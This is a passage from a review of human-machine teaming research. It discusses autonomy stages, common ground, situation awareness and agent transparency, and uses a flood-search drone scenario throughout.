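| Operator 1.0 | By hand, sometimes with mechanical machines that they control themselves | Simple tools, with all the expertise in the person |
| Operator 2.0 | With computers, such as design software and numerically controlled machine tools | They contain some knowledge as rules, but depend on people to understand and program them |
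| Operator 3.0 | In cooperation with robots and computers | They begin to be independent, sensing their surroundings and reconfiguring themselves |
| Operator 4.0 | With intelligent machines that help when the situation or the team requires it | Interdependent with people |

Romero and colleagues did not mean that each generation replaces the last, and the same factory can have a skilled worker at a hand-operated lathe and a robot a few metres away. Their description of Operator 4.0 covers only half of interdependence, because it explains what the machine does for the worker but not how it depends on the worker. The description also reads more like an aim for designers than a record of what factories have achieved.

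In the 1950s, a commercial aircraft needed a pilot, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better voice communication made the radio operator unnecessary, and inertial navigation, which tracks an aircraft's position from its own movements, replaced the navigator. Computers that monitored the engines and the fuel, hydraulic and electrical systems then replaced the flight engineer. The two remaining pilots mainly plan, supervise and make decisions.

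This is good evidence that machines became independent one function at a time, but weaker evidence that people and machines moved towards interdependence. A crew relied on its navigator at least as much as later crews relied on the navigation unit, and the navigator could also notice when the captain was tired.

The relationship between the two pilots is the best example in the cockpit of interdependence, the final stage. They work together throughout the flight, but a modern airliner's certification requires that one pilot can fly it if the other becomes incapacitated. Proposals for a single pilot therefore need another way to keep the aircraft flying if that pilot becomes incapacitated.

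### Scales of autonomy and readiness

Most scales of autonomy, including those that Baker and Phillips reviewed, stop at independence. They also compare gaining autonomy to growing up, from newborn baby to adult. Clough's scale for drones goes beyond the single machine, since the top five of its 11 levels are for groups of aircraft. But those levels cover coordination among drones, not how well the drones work with an operator.

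Baker and Phillips's own spacecraft scale almost reverses Covey's order, because it makes collaboration the last step before independence, while Covey puts it afterwards. At level 4 the spacecraft collaborates with people on the ground to plan missions. At level 5 it plans them itself, and people only check on it occasionally.

Hobbs and colleagues instead measure whether an autonomous system is mature enough to use and whether people trust it. Their group's members came from the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites. They rate readiness and trust separately, each on a nine-step scale.

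| Level | Readiness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone has identified a use, but nobody has written any code | The designer finds the concept acceptable |
| 5 | The system works in real time with highly realistic inputs | An operator finds it acceptable and understandable in a simulation |
| 9 | It has succeeded in operations for several programmes | All the operators accept and understand it, even in conditions known to cause errors |

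People are over-confident in the system if their trust exceeds its readiness, and under-confident if their trust is lower than its readiness. Neither scale measures interdependence. A manually steered drone could reach level 9 on both, while a highly interdependent drone could still be an untested prototype.

The advantage of these scales is that each step specifies evidence a buyer can request. They still need work. The software requirement at level 7 repeats the one at level 3, where only early prototypes are needed, even though level 6 already requires code that meets flight standards. This is probably a copying error. Hobbs and colleagues also expect further research to refine the trust levels.

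### Objections to the stages

A drone does not mature the way a child does. Engineers can replace its software overnight, and the new version may be better at flying alone but worse at requesting help. Parents also expect a child to leave home eventually, which is not what an operator wants from a drone. However, the useful part of the model is the set of ways a team can respond when the link drops, and a designer can specify these without the psychology.

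Teams can also develop while the machine stays the same. Hobbs and colleagues describe a test in Chile's Atacama Desert in which a European Space Agency team gave an autonomous rover increasingly complex tasks over several days, as it came to trust the rover. The team moved away from close control, though the rover's software may not have changed.

A more practical problem is the lack of an accepted measure of a team's stage. Two engineers could examine the same drones and disagree about whether they were independent or interdependent. Removing each party in turn provides part of a measure, because it tests how well the other manages alone, but the engineers would also need to know whether the team does better together than either party does alone. Even part of this takes a lot of work. In the colonoscopy studies, researchers still disagree after thousands of examinations about whether doctors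 get worse without the AI, and they have not had to ask what the AI could do without the doctors.

A team can also be at several stages at once. A flood drone may be independent at keeping itself level, interdependent with the operator at recognising people, and dependent on the operator for permission to confirm a sighting. Giving each function its own stage, as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens did with levels of automation, makes the model more complex but more useful for planning. A drone's fallback is limited by its weakest essential function, so a drone that can choose its own streets will still stop in an outage if it needs an answer about each sighting before it moves on.

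The most basic objection is to the order of the stages. People and machines depend on each other in any joint work, so interdependence cannot be only the final stage. When an operator steers a drone by hand, the operator depends on the drone's pictures and the drone depends on the steering. A machine also does not always have to become independent first. The robot that won the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge for Johnson and colleagues' team was not given the ability to recognise a hose, because its operator could do that easily.

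The best reply uses Johnson and colleagues' own distinction between required and opportunistic relationships. Required relationships can exist from the beginning, but an opportunistic relationship exists only where each party could manage alone. For any one function, opportunistic interdependence therefore cannot come before independence, which makes it the last stage.

This reading of the model suggests that where an outage would be dangerous, designers should give each party enough ability to turn a required relationship into an opportunistic one. They do not need to do so everywhere, because extra ability costs money and Rauffet warns that a more interdependent agent can overload the operator with information and requests. The flood agency may also want to keep some dependence on purpose. It can still require the operator's permission before anyone removes a building from the search list,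 no matter how capable its drones become.

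## Communication and coordination

An opportunistic relationship is useful only if each party finds out in time what the other needs. Teammates can often communicate these needs in few words because they interpret each other using common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share and know they share.

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) describes a relay race in which a runner approaching from behind calls "stick" and the teammate in front reaches back for the baton. A passer-by would not know what the word meant, and a full explanation would waste the runner's breath.

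### How teams build and lose common ground

Klein and colleagues extend the psychologist Herbert Clark's work on common ground in conversation to joint work. Some common ground, such as training and familiar procedures, exists before the work starts. More comes from what the members have done together, and the rest from what they can see at the moment. The most useful common ground covers each member's role, skills and goals, the routines the team can carry out, and each member's "stance", which includes how tired or rushed that person is.

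In *Grounding in communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) call the process of keeping common ground up to date "grounding". The speaker and listener try to establish that the listener has understood. How hard they try depends on their purpose. A nod may be enough in friendly chat, but people negotiating a contract test each other's understanding much more thoroughly. Klein and colleagues list six things that teams do to support common ground.

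| Activity | Example from the flood search |
|---|---|
| Preparing | Before take-off, everyone agrees that "clear" means someone has looked inside |
| Sustaining | The operator reminds the boat crews that the care home comes first |
| Updating | A drone that lost its link receives the list of streets cleared in the meantime |
| Monitoring | The operator checks whether each drone's next street makes sense |
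| Detecting anomalies | A drone turns towards a street that the operator thought was finished |
| Repairing | The operator finds out whose list is wrong and corrects it |

Working together also requires an agreement, usually unspoken, which Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact. Each party gives up some of its immediate goals for the joint work, stays reasonably predictable, helps to repair misunderstandings, and warns the others before dropping out. In an example adapted from Cohen and Levesque, Bob doesn't know the way home from a party and plans to follow Alice's car. If Alice has agreed to this, she slows down for him and avoids complicated short cuts. If a friend arranged this instead, neither can be sure what the other accepted. Then, when Alice turns into a side street, Bob may decide she is lost and give up, leaving her to circle back and look for him.

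Johnson and colleagues also require teammates to be mutually predictable. When teammates share a routine, this predictability makes even silence informative. If a drone always reports lit windows, the operator can take silence to mean that it has found none, provided the link is working. But Klein and colleagues point out that a machine that adapts to its operator becomes harder to predict, which may make the operator reluctant to adapt in return.

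Common ground erodes all the time because team members see different information and interpret it differently. The most common serious failure begins when one person wrongly believes that another knows something. The other person doesn't know to ask, and the first takes the silence as confirmation. In a flight simulator, a crew had to work out whether a wing tank was leaking or the gauge was faulty. The captain asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no, because he was managing to hold the unbalanced aircraft level. The captain took this to mean that the gauge was faulty, and the crew needed another ten minutes to confirm that the leak was real.

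Automation can disrupt coordination by changing a plan without clearly alerting the operator. In a simulation study by Sarter and Woods, pilots had programmed altitude limits for a landing when air traffic control changed the runway. The software accepted the new runway and deleted the limits, which a human colleague would have known still applied. The only sign was that two indications disappeared from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed, and 12 of the other 14 noticed too late to avoid breaking the limits.

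Misunderstandings are harder to correct when team members are in different places. *Multiteam Systems Handling Time-Sensitive Targets* compares human teams that searched for terrorists in a scenario, either from one location or from several. In one run with separated teams, a report of suspicious people at a cottage was logged as at least three suspects somewhere else. The error lasted the whole operation and took up much of the decision-making. Telephones were available, but nobody used them to check. Similar misunderstandings arose when the team was in one place, but its members cleared them up much sooner.

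### The common frame of reference and the common work space

Hoc's *common frame of reference*, a closely related concept from French research on human-machine cooperation, is the agents' shared representation of the situation, the team, and each other as resources. It helps them manage the interference that Hoc considers central to cooperation. In Rauffet's summary of Hoc's account, agents maintain the common frame by agreeing on goals, plans and roles, and with more experience they develop a common code for communicating and models of themselves and each other.

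A screen can display part of this frame, in what Millot and Pacaux-Lemoine call a *common work space*. Researchers have studied versions of it for air traffic control, driving and manufacturing. In the flood search, it would be a map on which the operator and the drones both record sightings, searched streets and next moves. An operator taking over at noon could then see what had happened without getting separate updates from four drones and three boat crews.

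Team members can interpret a shared display differently. Klein and colleagues warn that people who look at the same scene can wrongly assume they understand it the same way. If the drone's program marks a street grey to show that it has been photographed, but a boat crew takes grey to mean "nobody left inside", the mistake will spread faster through the map than it would have by radio. Separate symbols for the two meanings would help, as would a note of who made each entry and when.

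### Know-how-to-cooperate, and pushing and pulling information

Millot and Lemoine distinguish an agent's know-how, its ability to do the task, from its *know-how-to-cooperate*. Know-how-to-cooperate has an internal part, modeling what the other agents intend and expect, and an external part, observing and communicating with them. It also includes making the others' work easier. A drone, for example, can be excellent at finding people but have almost no know-how-to-cooperate.

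Much of this skill is knowing when to push information, by offering it before anyone asks, and when to pull it, by asking for it. Pushing well requires an agent to anticipate what somebody else needs, while pulling only requires it to recognise what it lacks itself. Pulling doesn't help when the agent is unaware that anything is missing, as in the fuel-leak case.

Each message takes attention, so agents cannot simply send operators everything. Klein and colleagues cite aviation accidents in which interruptions, such as air traffic controllers questioning pilots in the middle of a checklist, contributed to missed steps. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers. It separates information that only keeps people aware from information meant to influence a decision, which includes both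 advice on request and advice that a robot volunteers. A drone can show its battery level on the map without alerting the operator, but it should interrupt to warn that it must leave a stranded family in two minutes, because that warning is meant to influence a decision.

Suppose a boat crew has checked the north side of Mill Street. The operator tells a drone, "Mill Street is done", pushing information that should save it time. The drone acknowledges the message and removes all 40 buildings on the street from its list. The operator meant only the north side and takes the acknowledgement to mean that the drone will now search the south side. The drone doesn't ask which side the operator meant because its program treats the message as complete.

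Twelve minutes later, the operator notices that there are no pictures of the south side and asks when the drone will get there. This pull exposes the error when the drone replies that the street is no longer on its list. The operator explains that the crew checked only the north side and that unchecked buildings must stay on the list. The drone restores 20 buildings, reports their numbers and estimates that it will arrive in three minutes, so the operator can confirm the repair.

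The mistake was to treat an acknowledgement as proof of understanding. Following Clark, Klein and colleagues write that the recipient of a message has to notice it, take in its contents, understand it and act on it. A sensible action is good evidence that the recipient completed the earlier steps, but receipt alone is poor evidence of the later ones. If the drone had replied that it was removing 40 buildings on both sides, the operator could have corrected it immediately. Klein and colleagues doubt that such read-backs help much between people, because people tend to repeat only what they are unsure about. They think it helps more to explain the purpose of a request. But a machine can read back every time, so the method may suit drones better than people, at least for actions that are hard to undo.

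### Interactive team cognition

Researchers disagree about where a team's knowledge is. Many study shared mental models, the compatible pictures of the task that members have in their heads. Interactive team cognition, a theory that Nancy Cooke and three colleagues published in 2013, treats team cognition as the activity of interacting. It holds that this activity is inseparable from its context and should be measured in the whole team. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) states that a team will probably fail if its members do not coordinate, even if they have the right knowledge between them.

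The theory came from experiments, summarised in *Human-Autonomy Teaming: Can Autonomy be a Good Team Player?* (Cooke, 2019), in which crews of three flew a simulated reconnaissance drone. New crews kept improving for about four 40-minute missions, although their members' knowledge changed mostly during the first. In another experiment, 39 crews returned after a break of three to five weeks or ten to 13 weeks, some with the same members and some with new ones. Only crews with the same members and the shorter break did not perform worse. The quality of interaction improved in crews with new members but not in the others, and measured knowledge did not change in either group.

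These findings show that interaction can change while measured knowledge stays the same. But the tests may have missed some relevant knowledge, such as how much detail a particular colleague wants. In *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, Josten (2026) warns against treating all interaction as cognition. He accepts an exchange as evidence of cognition only if it concerns the task, another member takes it up, and it changes the team's understanding, plan or coordination. The theory is closer to Klein and colleagues' account than it first appears, since they too describe common ground as a process of testing and repair.

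### The synthetic teammate experiments

Cooke's group then replaced one of the three crew members with software, which let them test the theory on a teammate that had task knowledge but limited skill in interaction. The pilot controls the aircraft's heading, altitude and speed. The navigator plans the route and passes on speed and altitude limits, and the photographer adjusts the camera and takes the pictures. They communicate by text chat. At each target, the navigator should inform the pilot, then the pilot and photographer should negotiate a suitable altitude and speed, and finally the photographer should tell the other two whether the picture is good.

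The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the software pilot in ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thought, rather than with a language model. The pilot had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, and it could handle misspelled messages. In 120 test runs with simple programs as partners, it scored an average of 889, while pilots in the later experiment averaged 767. Cooke and colleagues nevertheless predicted that it would do better on its own than as a team player, because it would send and request information at the wrong times and fail to adapt to different teammates.

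The main experiment had 30 teams, ten in each of three conditions. The navigator and photographer were always participants. The pilot was the software, an inexperienced participant, or an experienced experimenter who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right times. The table combines Cooke's results with those in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018).

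| Measure | Software pilot | Inexperienced pilot | Experienced pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance over the mission | No different from inexperienced | No different from software | Best |
| Efficiency in processing targets | Worst, and declined over time | Middle | Best |
| Team situation awareness | Lower than experienced | Lower than experienced | Best |
| Coordination over time | Stable | Less stable | Less stable |

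The awareness score measures how a team responds to unexpected changes, such as a new target in the middle of a mission, rather than what each member knows. A team scores well if it notices the change in time and only the members who are needed take corrective action.

The software pilot gave fewer status updates and asked fewer questions than human pilots. Its teams relied more on asking for information (pulling) than on volunteering it (pushing), and their members had to repeat requests more often. In one chat extract covering about ten minutes, the photographer told the pilot twice within a minute to move on, and the software pilot sent only three messages, all questions. Cooke attributes the inefficiency to a failure to anticipate teammates' needs. She also suggests that the human members picked up the software's habits, so that one poor communicator affected the whole team.

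Communication was more stable in the teams with the software, which repeated much the same pattern from target to target, while the all-human teams varied theirs. Some stability helps people predict each other, but too much may leave a team unable to respond when a target needs different treatment. Cooke reports a "sweet spot" between too little stability and too much.

The experienced pilots show how much one good coordinator may improve a team. They were also better trained at flying, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of their coordination from that of their flying skill. With ten teams in each condition, the lack of a difference in mission performance does not prove that the software was as good as an inexperienced person.

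A follow-up experiment deliberately introduced failures while an experimenter pretended to be the software pilot. Cooke gives the number of teams as both 21 and 22, and each flew ten missions over two sessions. Teams overcame 65% of display failures and 64% of failures in which the supposed software misunderstood a message. With practice, they got better at handling display failures but worse at handling misunderstandings. Near the end of the last mission, a simulated attacker took control of the pilot, which flew into the wrong area while sending normal messages. Only 41% of teams overcame this. A team that checks common ground only through chat is unlikely to notice such an attack, and has to compare the pilot's reports with the aircraft's actual course.

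### Dialogue between two fighter pilots

A machine might also monitor a conversation without taking part in it. Rauffet and his colleagues designed a method called COWORK² to identify when a team's common ground is at risk. It divides a mission into collective tasks, measures workload and communication during each, and groups the tasks by how likely the collective work is to suffer.

Researchers studied French Navy pilots who were training for promotion in Rafale fighter simulators. A lead pilot and a wingman, both human, talked by radio from separate rooms. The researchers monitored the lead pilot's heart rate and pupil size, and coded the radio traffic for six signs of trouble or repair: unexpected silences, talking at the same time, hesitations, self-corrections, requests to repeat, and requests for a situation report. Because of technical problems, they got usable data from only three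 of the five pilots, over nine missions.

An expert divided the 26 collective tasks into 15 routine flight management tasks and 11 combat tasks. The lead pilot's workload was high in nine of the combat tasks, including intercepting a target and self-protection, but in none of the routine ones. Requests for clarification rose in six combat tasks and only one routine task, joining up in formation. Most communication errors occurred during a long briefing in which a controller gave the pilots many details in a single message. Hesitations increased during landing, when workload was low, perhaps because the pilots were tired.

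The classification by communication is fragile. A second clustering method reproduced only one of its four groups, and follow-up comparisons found no significant differences between the four. The signs are also ambiguous. Rauffet treats requests for clarification as evidence that collective work is deteriorating, but a pilot who asks "say again" is also repairing common ground. A team that never asks could be in more danger, as the fuel-leak crew was.

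A prototype based on these results could prompt one pilot to repeat or clarify something for the other. Rauffet recognises that too many prompts could disrupt the team. The prototype would be most useful if it could detect misunderstandings that neither pilot had noticed, but the experiment did not test this.

### Conversational agents

Language models removed one of the software pilot's main limits, since they can discuss almost any task in ordinary language. In 2004, Klein and colleagues gave the example of a driver asking for the "least confusing" route, which a navigation service could not handle because it would have to find out which landmarks the driver knows. A modern conversational agent can easily ask about them, but it may not do so unless prompted.

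*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025), the largest of the recent experiments, studied office work. In it, 2,310 people were randomly assigned to work with either another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank. Partners could exchange messages and edit text and images in a shared online workspace, a modern form of common work space. In the version posted in March 2025, working with an agent increased communication by 137%. People sent 23% fewer social messages to an agent than to a human partner, focused more on the content, and did 20% less text editing themselves.

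Unlike the software pilot, these agents did not say too little. But by Josten's standard, the extra messages do not prove better coordination. Some of them probably replaced editing, since a person can tell an agent to rewrite a sentence instead of rewriting it themselves. The partners also saw the same advertisement on the screen and had little to lose from a misunderstanding, unlike an operator who cannot see the street that a drone has just crossed off.

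*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) found a more persistent weakness in records of everyday use. Language models were three times less likely than people to start a clarification and 16 times less likely to make a follow-up request. Early failures to establish mutual understanding also predicted later breakdowns. The drone in the Mill Street exchange similarly acted on one meaning of an ambiguous message without checking for another.

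Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They gave models the same instructions either all at once or in pieces over several messages. Performance was on average 39% lower when the instructions came in pieces, largely because models made assumptions early, attempted an answer too soon and then failed to recover. The user was simulated by software, and real people might have corrected the errors sooner. But instructions during a flood also arrive in pieces, as the boats report back and the water rises.

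In these studies, agents therefore still have trouble anticipating what a partner means or needs and repairing mistakes, as older agents did, although they understand and produce language much better. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, the 2026 review, likewise cites earlier findings that teams with AI had weaker shared cognition and more coordination problems than all-human teams. Newer models have since surpassed those used in the 2025 experiments, and a designer can instruct an agent to ask before it acts on an ambiguous order. None of the experiments repeated the reconnaissance task, in which three teammates depend on each other's information under time pressure. Repeating it with a current language model as the pilot, and scoring pushes, pulls and responses to surprises in the same way, would show how much of the software pilot's trouble came from its limited language.

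## Shared awareness and transparent machines

Team members can exchange many messages and still lack a fact that one of them urgently needs. Researchers therefore also study situation awareness, often by examining whether operators know more and decide better when a machine is transparent. Transparency is how well a machine lets its operator understand its aims, reasoning, limits and expected results.

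### Endsley's three levels

Most of the research starts from Mica Endsley's 1995 theory, which divides situation awareness into perception, comprehension and projection. For an operator, perception is seeing that three of the four flood drones have 30% of their battery left. Comprehension is understanding that all three will have to fly home at about the same time. Projection is foreseeing that in twenty minutes only one drone will be left to cover the district where the water is rising fastest.

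Each level builds on the one before, so misreading a battery gauge also makes the forecast wrong. But an operator can read every gauge correctly and still not realise that the drones will leave together. Even complete awareness doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because the operator may foresee the gap but have no spare drone to fill it.

### Individual, shared and team awareness

People often use "shared awareness" for several different things.

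| Term | Meaning | Example from the flood search |
|---|---|---|
| Individual awareness | What one person knows about the situation | The operator knows that a drone is about to fly home |
| Shared awareness | Members have the same picture where their roles overlap | The operator and a boat crew agree on which roof the crew is heading for |
| Team awareness | Each member knows what that member's own role requires | The operator knows the state of the batteries, and the crew knows how strong the current is |
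| Shared mental models | Members have compatible knowledge of how the task, equipment and teammates work | Both know that a drone flies home when its battery falls to 20% |

Sharing more information does not always help a team. A boat crew that received all four battery readings would know more of what the operator knows but have less attention for the water. Members can also share a mistaken belief. If the operator and the crew both believe that the care home is empty when residents are still upstairs, a researcher who only compares their answers with each other would miss the error.

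Team awareness is also hard to express as an average. Suppose the operator needs to know ten things and the crew needs to know six. If the operator knows all ten and the crew knows three, the team has 13 of the 16 facts, or 81%, but the crew lacks half of what it needs.

Mental models usually change more slowly than awareness does. The National Academies explain that a person's mental model helps them predict how a task will develop, while shared models help members predict what their teammates will need. For example, a crew that knows the 20% rule (a shared model) and hears that a drone is at 23% (awareness) can work out, without asking, that it will soon lose its view from above.

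In *Increasing Robot Autonomy Effectively Using the Science of Teams*, Schuster and Jentsch (2013) treat awareness as something each person in a team builds individually, with the robot as a source of information. They propose that a highly autonomous robot leaves its operator poorly informed mainly when the two have little reason to talk. A person and a robot watching separate buildings can ignore each other. If they watch separate rooms of one building, the people one sees may matter to the other, so exchanging information helps with the job and keeps the person up to date. Schuster and Jentsch left this hypothesis for others to test, but it fits the Blocks World experiment, in which the most independent agent was the hardest to follow.

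### In what sense a machine can be aware

For the purposes of teamwork, a machine is aware of something if it keeps an up-to-date record of it, can relate that record to its task, and changes its behaviour accordingly. An engineer can test this by changing the situation. If a boat crosses a drone's path, the drone should update the boat's position, estimate where the boat is going and adjust its route if necessary. Passing the test doesn't imply that the drone experiences anything.

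Endsley's levels can describe failures of this functional awareness. In the Uber crash, the main failures came after perception, since the car detected the pedestrian several seconds before impact. Its software failed at comprehension when it kept reclassifying her, and without using her earlier movements it had little basis for projecting her path.

Schuster and Jentsch measure only what the human knows, which avoids the question of machine awareness and any assumption that a robot processes information as a person does. This is reasonable for evaluating an operator's display, but it leaves out the machine's half of an interdependent team, because a drone also needs a usable record of what the operator is doing.

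### The three levels of agent transparency

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) use Endsley's levels to decide what a machine should display. Their model also draws on a computer science framework that describes an agent by its beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the program's information about the world, desires are its goals, and intentions are the goals it has committed to pursuing.

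| Level | What the display explains | What a flood drone might display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goal and plan | "Searching Canal Street. Battery 41%. Next: school roof." |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | "School chosen before nearer houses because the water there is deeper. Side lane avoided because of wires." |
| 3 | The outcome it predicts, and how uncertain that is | "Search will take 9 to 14 minutes. Enough battery for one second look. Detector less reliable in this glare." |

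Each of Endsley's levels builds on the one before it, but a display can skip one of Chen's levels. For example, an operator who is short of time may need only the plan and its likely result.

A display can show this information with graphics instead of text. Chen and colleagues describe a prototype that draws a proposed route as a dashed line and makes the line solid once the operator confirms the route. In another design, a vehicle's icon is larger if it can arrive sooner and more opaque if it has the right equipment, so an operator can see at a glance why the program did not choose the nearest vehicle. When a vehicle loses its radio link, the map can mark where the link failed, where the vehicle was going and where its programming will take it instead, which would make an outage much less alarming for the flood operator.

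Uncertainty is harder to display. People tend to misjudge extreme probabilities, and the scale used affects how people read them. A rise from 95% to 99% looks small, but the same change as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks about five times better. Chen and colleagues found the research on this far from clear. They cautiously recommend ranges and pictures over bare probabilities, along with training in how to read them.

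Transparency is a property of the machine and its display, so even a perfectly transparent drone does not give awareness to an operator who is looking at another screen. Transparency should not always increase trust either, since operators should trust a detector less if the display reveals that it is unreliable.

### What the machine shows about the person

Joseph Lyons proposed a broader account of transparency in 2013. According to *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), it separates what a robot communicates about itself and its surroundings from what it communicates about its understanding of the human.

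| Subject | Lyons's model | What the robot communicates | Flood drone example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself and its surroundings | Intentional | Its purpose, and when it might override an order | It will fly home at 20% battery even if told to stay |
| | Task | Its goal, progress, abilities and typical errors | It has searched 12 of 20 roofs and often misses people in deep shade |
| | Analytical | How it reaches decisions | It ranks streets by water depth and number of residents |
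| | Environment | What it detects around it | It has measured strong gusts near the church tower |
| The human | Teamwork | Who is responsible for what, and how much freedom it currently has | It lists the sightings that it expects the operator to check |
| | Human state | Its estimate of the person's condition | It has classed the operator as busy and is holding back minor alerts |

The last two rows matter because the machine's estimate of the operator can be wrong. A drone might stop sending alerts because it has classed the operator as busy. If it displays that estimate, the operator can see why the alerts have stopped and correct the estimate if it is wrong.

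Chen's group later extended its own model so that information also flows from the person to the machine. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a simulated robot mule that carries supplies for soldiers and displays its estimate of what the squad is doing. Suppose a drone avoids a street because its map shows a helicopter landing zone there. If it displays that reason, an operator who knows that the landing zone has moved can tell it to ignore the constraint. Otherwise, the operator might never discover that the route was poor.

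### Measuring awareness

Researchers cannot observe awareness directly, and each of the main ways to estimate it has a weakness.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen-simulation questions | Researchers stop the simulation without warning, hide the screens and ask about the situation | It interrupts the work and tests memory, even for facts the person could simply look up |
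| Questions during work | Researchers ask while the work continues and the screens stay visible, and record accuracy and response time | Each question adds work and may point the person to something they had overlooked |
| Self-rating | People score their own awareness, usually afterwards | They cannot take account of what they don't know they missed |
| Gaze | An eye tracker records where the person looks | People can look at something without understanding it |

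The best-known frozen-simulation method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. In a simulated flood, a researcher could ask which drone has the least battery (perception), why it has left its route (comprehension), and which streets will still be unsearched in ten minutes (projection). The researcher then compares the answers with the simulation's records. Field studies have to rely on the other methods because researchers can't pause a real flood.

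Self-rating takes little effort and doesn't interrupt anyone, but it can be badly misleading. In the Mill Street misunderstanding, the operator believed that a drone was about to search the south side when it had already crossed those buildings off. If asked for a rating during those twelve minutes, the operator might well have given a high one. After a mission, people may also rate their awareness by how well the mission went.

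Some questionnaires add another problem by combining awareness with workload. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique asks people to rate their understanding, the demands on their attention, and how much attention they had available. It calculates:

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

On seven-point scales, someone who rates understanding and supply at 5 and demand at 6 scores 4. If demand falls to 2 and the other ratings stay the same, the score rises to 8, although the person understands the situation no better. The score may still be useful as a record of how the work felt.

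### The experiment by Mercado and colleagues

In 2016, Mercado and colleagues published one of the best-known tests of Chen's model. College students directed several unmanned vehicles from a screen. For each mission, a planning agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as an alternative. The students weighed the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities against the commander's aims. Before each mission, they also received four intelligence messages, two of them relevant.

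Bhaskara reports how often they accepted the agent's recommendation when it was right, which is known as correct use.

| Display | What it added | Correct use |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | The plan alone | 76% |
| With reasoning | Text and a diagram of the factors behind the recommendation | 87% |
| With reasoning and uncertainty | Notes such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" | 89% |

The reasoning accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and the last two percentage points were not significant. Response time and the students' workload ratings did not change significantly. Self-reported trust rose, but only when the agent also disclosed its uncertainty.

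To judge a display, researchers need to measure correct rejection (how often people turn down wrong advice) as well as correct use, because someone who always agrees with the agent scores 100% on correct use. According to the 2018 paper from Chen's group, the students did best on both measures when they had the fullest display, so they were not just agreeing more often.

### Forecasts, uncertainty and extra detail

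Mercado's fullest display combined predictions with uncertainty, so a follow-up by Stowers and colleagues separated the two. Performance was again highest with the fullest display, and workload again did not rise, but participants took longer to respond. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) reports that an interface built on Chen's model seemed less usable to users when it displayed uncertainty, even though performance improved.

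In the robot mule experiment, participants watched for threats while monitoring the mule through four versions of its display, and answered questions modelled on Endsley's technique. When the display included predictions as well as reasons, they were better at explaining the mule's actions and predicting what it would do next. The simpler display already showed the reasons, so comprehension may have improved because seeing the expected outcome helped people make sense of them. Adding uncertainty to the display brought no further benefit. The effects were modest, with the choice of display accounting for about 6% of the variation in comprehension scores.

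That experiment was the only one of the five in Bhaskara's review that measured situation awareness. The others measured decisions, response times, trust or workload. The model has "situation awareness" in its name, but this was thin evidence that transparency works by making people more aware.

Adding detail to an explanation can undo its benefit. In a study by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy with help from RoboLeader, a program that sometimes recommended a new route. One version gave no reason, a second gave a reason such as dense fog ahead, and a third also gave the age of the report, such as one hour. When participants had no information of their own about the new route, the reason made them less likely to accept recommendations uncritically and improved their choices. Adding the age of the report returned results to about the same level as giving no reason. An hour-old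 fog report is ambiguous because the fog might have cleared.

Participants also reported more trust in the two versions they performed worse with, so trust ratings are a poor way to choose between displays. In a second experiment, where participants had information about both routes, explanations seemed to hurt participants prone to complacency more than they helped anyone else.

### When transparency makes wrong advice more acceptable

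*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* (2024) cites reviews from 2020, 2022 and 2023 which found that transparency can make people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or adding to their workload. Studies of experts in more realistic settings, including nuclear plant control and ship navigation, have also generally found better performance with transparency. But some experiments have found drawbacks. In one by Helldin and colleagues, information about a classifier's accuracy and uncertainty improved decisions but made them slower and increased workload.

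Explanations can also persuade people to accept wrong advice, which is a more serious concern. The 2024 paper's own experiment tested this with 131 students, who each chose between two vehicles for 200 missions. A program recommended one of the two and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, its display included charts showing how it had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account.

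With the charts, students accepted right advice considerably more often, decided faster and reported less workload, but they did not get better at rejecting wrong advice. They could tell right advice from wrong more accurately, which on its own should have increased correct rejections too, but they had also become more inclined to agree, and the two effects cancelled out. In an earlier experiment by Bhaskara's group, transparency reduced correct rejections.

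Suppose a program gives the flood operator 100 recommendations to remove a building from the search list, and 25 are wrong.

| | Advice alone | Advice with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 60 of 75 | 68 of 75 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 15 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Correct decisions | 75 | 83 |
| Occupied buildings removed from the list | 10 | 10 |

The operator's accuracy improves from 75% to 83%, but ten occupied buildings still drop out of the search. If the reasons also made the operator a little too agreeable, and correct rejections fell to 12, the number of occupied buildings lost from the search would rise to 13. Accuracy would still be 80%, above the original 75%, so an agency that looked only at accuracy would adopt the display.

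Defenders of transparency can reply that the outcome depends on what the machine discloses. In the 2024 experiment, when the program overlooked a condition, the only sign was a symbol missing from its chart. Missing information is difficult to notice, and even the experienced pilots failed to spot that their altitude limits had disappeared from the display. Students who found a mistake still had to work out whether it changed the answer, because some mistakes were harmless. A list of the conditions the program had ignored might have been more useful than a chart of those it had considered. Mavridou and colleagues give a related example of good decision support, an aid that notifies the person when it has too little data to make a recommendation.

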